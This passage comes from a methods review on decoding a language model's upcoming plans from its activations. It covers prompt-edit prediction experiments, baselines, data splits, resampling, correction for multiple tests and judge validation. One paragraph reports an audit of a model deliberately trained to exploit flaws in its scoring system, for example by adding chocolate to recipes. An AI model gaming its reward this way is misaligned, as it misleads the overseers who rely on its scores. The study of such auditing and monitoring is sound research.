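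Another of their experiments avoids the problem of promoting a word. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited descriptions of the formula so that they described a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction, although the edit contained no instruction to write one. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

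### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

If a decoded text reveals what drives a model's output, it should help someone predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with CHIVE, an automated system for finding and investigating unexpected behaviour. (The lead author also led the work on activation oracles.)

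CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model looks for something surprising in them. An automated investigator then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a function called "randomNum" with inputs named "max" and "min", and it gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which suggests that the original names had misled Gemma.

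The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. A language model, the predictor, read the original transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The true cases were edits that had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the false cases were edits that had changed it by no more than 15. Some predictors were also allowed up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features.

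The table shows the AUC for 1,294 proposed edits, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The results were similar when the target was Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or returning descriptions of more tokens didn't help either.

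The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the edits that had an effect and 10% of those that didn't, mostly towards "no effect". This lowered its accuracy on the first group from 73% to 63% and raised it on the second from 74% to 81%. In one case, Gemma had used the name "xqc" in a request to a software tool because "xqc" was the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

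The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only three cases. They contained weaker clues more often, but those clues gave the predictor almost no information beyond what was in the transcript. A plan decoder might likewise correctly report that the next sentence will say the bridge closed, but not indicate which fact in the prefix led the model to write it.

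### Why the tools did better in audits

Similar tools have helped in audits of models that researchers trained to hide something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder could find the underlying cause even without the training data. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement.

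Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the behaviour arises. Narrow training leaves a strong trace unrelated to the current prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. The causes in CHIVE were ordinary parts of the prompt, such as the name of an input, and did not stand out. A decoder's success at finding a secret word or a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence that it will explain everyday text.

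They also describe several limits to their negative result. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor allowed to change the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The best achievable score is unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. CHIVE covers only behaviour that a clean edit to the prompt can explain, whereas interpretability tools would be most useful where no such edit exists. The missing causal link may be in the activations but beyond what current tools can report, or finding it may require analysing the model's weights or circuits.

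In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This is some evidence against the idea that a model has special access to the causes of its own output, although the earlier study of models describing their own features did find an advantage.

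### What a failed intervention shows

An intervention can fail even when the model has a plan, for example if the experimenter changes the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan. The choice of layer mattered in their audit too. The descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer covered some of the model's odd habits but never the scoring system behind them.

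A plan may also be spread over several tokens or components, so that changing only one does nothing. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found no measurable effect when they changed any single attention head, and almost none when they changed the top three together. If they had stopped there, they might have concluded that attention heads played no part in the rhyme.

A null result supports a conclusion only about the places the experimenter changed, and only if the change could have worked. The animal experiment covered every layer, so the choice of layer can't explain its result, but it covered only one token. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet result is harder to interpret because their automatic search found only some of the rhyme features, and the ones it missed could have preserved the original plan.

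The evidence against a planning site at the line break in Qwen3-32B is much stronger. Ma and Rui replaced the activations there at all layers at once, and only 1 of 100 completions used the new rhyme. The same procedure at the last word of the first line changed 76 of 100, so the method works on this model. This is good evidence that Qwen gets the rhyme from somewhere other than the line break, but it doesn't show that Qwen has no plan, or that a decoder reporting the rhyme from the line break has misread the activation.

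## A recommended set of validity checks

Plan decoding has no standard test yet. The checks below are a recommendation based on the evidence so far, and none of the studies described above ran all of them. A study needs only the checks that its claims require.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The decoded text has the right topic | It matches its own reference better than a blank run does, and better than it matches references on other topics |
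| It has the right details | It contains correct names, numbers or claims that are missing from the prefix, and does so more often than same-topic mismatches would by chance. A separate count shows how many of its claims are wrong |
| The match is specific to this example | It matches its own reference better than it matches other references on the same topic |
| The activation supplied the match | The decoder beats an equally well-trained text-only predictor that has the full prefix, or it can tell apart two models that would continue the same prefix differently |
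| The model used the content | Changing that content in the activation changes the later text as predicted, and control changes of similar size do not |

A decoded plan doesn't have to predict the text better than a text-only predictor for there to be evidence that the model uses it. A model may rely on a rhyme stored at the line break even if any reader could guess that rhyme from the first line. Conversely, Ma and Rui could read the rhyme at the line break in models that didn't use it there.

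### The steps in order

1. State the claim and the span of later text to match, such as the next paragraph or the next 40 tokens. A decoder that gets credit for matching anything on the next page has more chances to be right, so this choice has to come before the scores.
2. Split the documents into training, validation and test sets by prompt and topic.
3. Use the validation set to choose the layer, the number of activations, the decoder's prompt and the sampling temperature. Freeze all of these, along with the scores and the judge's version, before looking at the test set.
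4. Score every decoded text in at least three ways. One score should count shared words, preferably only names and numbers that the prefix lacks. Another should use an embedding model that played no part in training the decoder. The third should label individual claims as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Run four baselines: a blank run, pairs shuffled across topics, pairs shuffled within a topic, and a text-only predictor.
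6. Have the model rewrite each passage from the full prefix about ten times, at the original temperature, to estimate the ceiling.
7. Compare the judge's verdicts with human ratings of a random sample of real decoder outputs.
8. If the study claims that the model uses the decoded content, intervene on the activation and include a control such as the randomly chosen features in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments.

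The experimenter can shuffle pairs without any new decoding by scoring each decoded text against another document's reference. Shuffling within a topic requires planning a test set that contains several documents on each topic, written from different prompts.

Blank and noise runs should give the decoder as many activations as the real runs do. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes a test with magnetic brain recordings in which a model could exploit pure noise, because the length of the noise revealed the length of the sentence.

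### Splitting the data

A random split of paragraphs puts neighbouring paragraphs from the same document into both the training and test sets. In *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured the harm such overlap can do by retraining UniCoRN, a model that writes text from fMRI scans of people listening to stories. One common split put different people in the training and test sets, but they had heard the same stories, so all the test text also appeared in training.

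With that split, UniCoRN's BLEU-1 was 49.6% with the real scans and 47.4% with shuffled ones. On extra test data without any overlap, it scored 18.4%. When the researchers kept both the people and the text separate between training and test data, UniCoRN scored 22.8% with real scans and 18.2% with shuffled ones. The real-scan score fell by about half, but its lead over the shuffled-scan score, which could reflect real decoding, grew from 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

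Overlap between training and test data can also change which layer looks best. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) tested how well each layer of GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses to short passages. Layers that did well with randomly shuffled splits tended to do badly when the test data formed continuous blocks. The correlation between the two sets of results was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another. A plan decoding study with a leaky split could therefore choose the wrong layer and report too high a score.

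*Brain-to-Language Decoding* recommends choosing the train/test split to suit the claim. Holding out documents is enough to show that a decoder works on new documents about familiar topics, but showing that it works on new topics requires holding out whole topics. In either case, the experimenter should keep all samples from a prompt and its reworded versions on the same side of the split. The experimenter should also make the split before cutting documents into paragraphs, and use only the training documents to calculate any averages for rescaling activations.

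### Resampling by document

Paragraphs from one document tend to be easy or hard to decode together, so 1,000 paragraphs from 100 documents contain less information than 1,000 paragraphs from separate documents. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller gives a formula for the standard error of such grouped data. If every document has m paragraphs, and the scores of two paragraphs from the same document have a correlation of ρ, it simplifies to:

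grouped standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten paragraphs per document and a correlation of 0.3, the correct standard error is √3.7, or 1.9, times the ordinary one, which treats paragraphs as independent. The 1,000 paragraphs give about as much information as 270 independent ones. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times the ordinary one on three existing tests of language models with grouped questions.

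A bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The experimenter draws 100 documents at random from the 100 in the test set, allowing repeats, keeps every paragraph from each one, and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but it is convenient for the normalised score, which is a ratio of differences.

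Adjusting for related items often leaves the main conclusion intact. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares language models' research ideas, reports intervals that were 11% to 27% wider after resampling whole groups of related proposals, but the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

Decoding the same activation several times reduces noise from the decoder's sampling but doesn't increase the number of documents tested. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a bad idea because it changes the behaviour under study.

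### Paired comparisons

The decoder and its baselines should face the same paragraphs, and the experimenter should analyse the difference on each one. Some paragraphs are easier for every method, and subtracting removes that shared variation. If two methods have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and their scores have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

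For right-or-wrong verdicts, Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the examples on which two methods disagree. Suppose only the decoder is right on 30 paragraphs and only the text-only predictor is right on 18. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the decoder's lead could easily be due to chance. The test assumes independent examples, so it works best with one paragraph per document.

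### Correcting for many layers and scores

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake on a language model with random weights. Some components of the model's activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

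A plan decoding study that tries 28 layers with three scores runs 84 tests. At the usual 0.05 threshold, about four of them would look significant even if the decoder performed no better than chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0006 here. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/84, the next smallest with 0.05/83 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

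Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one pair seemed to differ in 19% of the simulations without a correction and in 4% with a Bonferroni correction. Among six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

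Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of null runs a study needs, from about 20 at the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 1,700 at 0.0006. Choosing one layer and one main score on the validation set avoids most of these extra runs, because the test set is then used for only one comparison.

### Validating the judge

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the judge's cases. These labels are used to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the match rate. The corrected rate needs a confidence interval because estimates from a small sample are uncertain. If the judge wrongly accepts 9 of 100 labeled non-matches, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If it also accepts 90% of true matches and 15% of all outputs, the decoder's true match rate could be anywhere from zero to about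 14%.

People should rate a separate sample for each decoder. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several systems without a good reason. This is especially risky in plan decoding because a judge may wrongly accept vague outputs more often. Suppose two decoders each match the reference 10% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of true matches from both, but it wrongly accepts 5% of the first decoder's failures and 12% of the second's, which are vaguer. If the experimenter corrects both results using the average false-acceptance rate of 8.5%, the first decoder appears to match 6% of the time and the second 14%.

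### An invented example

This example study is invented, although three of its scores (0.20, 0.55 and 0.82) match scores that Pochinkov and colleagues reported. In it, a decoder reads the activation at a paragraph break and writes the next paragraph. The test set has 200 documents, and the scores are average cosine similarities.

| Text | Cosine with the reference |
|---|---|
| Blank run | 0.20 |
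| Decoded text, shuffled across topics | 0.23 |
| Decoded text, shuffled within a topic | 0.48 |
| Decoded text | 0.55 |
| Text-only predictor | 0.57 |
| Regeneration from the full prefix | 0.82 |

The decoder scores nearly three times as high as the blank run, and a study that made only this comparison could report a normalised score of 0.56. But 0.28 of the 0.35 gain remains when the decoded text comes from a different document on the same topic. Using the same-topic score as the null lowers the normalised score to 0.07/0.34, or 0.21. Using the text-only predictor as the null makes it slightly negative.

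Suppose resampling by document gives a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.10 for the 0.07 gain over same-topic pairs. The decoder's score minus the text-only predictor's is −0.02. Each score has a standard error of 0.015 and their correlation is 0.6, so the difference has a standard error of 0.013 and a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.01.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Right topic | Supported |
| Right details | Undecided, because cosine can't show this |
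| Specific to this example | Supported, but the gain is small |
| Supplied by the activation | Not supported |
| Used by the model | Not tested |

The researchers could report that their decoder recovers the topic of the next paragraph and a little about its particular content, but that they found no advantage over reading the prefix. That result wouldn't justify saying that the activation holds no plan. Testing two models that continue the same prefixes differently would help settle the question.

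### A version for small budgets

A small study can use one paragraph from each of 100 documents, which removes the need to adjust for grouping, and one layer chosen in advance. A standard calculation shows what that many documents can detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference at the 0.05 level, the number of documents needed is roughly:

(2.8 × standard deviation of the paired differences / size of the difference)²

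If the standard deviation is 0.25, 100 documents are enough to detect a difference of 0.07, but detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 1,200 documents. A small study can therefore test whether a decoder beats same-topic pairs by a useful margin, but it can't distinguish two methods with nearly equal scores. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can do this calculation, resample by group and correct for multiple comparisons.

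Shuffled pairs take almost no effort, so even the smallest study should include them. Instead of training a text-only predictor, the experimenter can give the prefix to an existing language model and ask for the next paragraph. If that model beats the decoder, the experimenter can't claim the score shows that the match came from the activation. If the decoder wins, the result is weaker evidence than beating a trained predictor would be. Regenerating the text three times from each prefix gives a rough ceiling on the match score.

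One person can replace the judge by rating 50 decoded texts without knowing which half are paired with the wrong reference. Another check that takes little effort is the swap test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which measures whether the decoder's output changes when the activation comes from a clearly different context. If the output stays the same, it can't depend much on the activation.

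### What a paper should report

- The claim, the span of text to match, and when the researchers fixed them.
- The layer, the token positions and the number of activations the decoder reads.
- How the researchers split the data, with the number of topics, documents and paragraphs in each part.
- The versions, prompts and temperatures of the target model, decoder, embedding models and judge.
- The length of each method's outputs.
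- Raw scores for the decoder, every baseline and the ceiling, as well as any normalised scores.
- Paired differences with intervals, and whether those intervals cover the choice of documents, the decoder's sampling, the judge's errors or all three.
- The number of layers, prompts and scores the researchers tried, including those they dropped.
- The judge's error rates for each decoder, the size of the human-rated sample and the agreement between raters.
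- Decoded texts chosen at random, with their references.
- Any claim in the table above that the study didn't test.

### The cost of the checks, and whether they are too strict

The text-only predictor needs the most compute of any baseline, because training it takes about as much as training the decoder, or more if the prefixes are long. Ten regenerations multiply the compute needed to produce reference texts by eleven. Human ratings take time, and interventions can require a research project of their own. Many of the null runs take little compute or time by comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that tests on a finished system need no retraining, and that bootstrapping can reuse saved activations.

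A more serious objection is that strict controls could lead researchers to abandon useful tools. A decoder that only ties with a text-only predictor can still show what an activation contains. It may also take less compute to run as a monitor, since it reads one activation that the model has already computed, while a separate text-only model has to process the whole prefix. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't require its full set of checks for early work that looks for ideas to test later.

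The objection is a good reason not to require every decoder to pass one particular check before it is published or used. It is a weaker reason to skip the checks, because a claim that a decoder is useful also needs a baseline. If the purpose is to sort upcoming paragraphs by subject, the decoder should be compared with the alternative that takes the least compute, and the decoder in the invented example might pass. If the purpose is to warn of a specific harmful act that the prefix doesn't reveal, a decoder that only ties with the text-only predictor has not yet shown any benefit.

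The controls can also reject a good decoder by accident, because a small study may miss a real advantage over the text-only predictor. "No significant difference" should therefore never be the only evidence that two methods are equal. The interval is more informative. In the invented example, it rules out an advantage of more than about 0.01, and an advantage smaller than that would not matter for most uses. If the interval had run from −0.10 to 0.06, the right response would have been to collect more documents.
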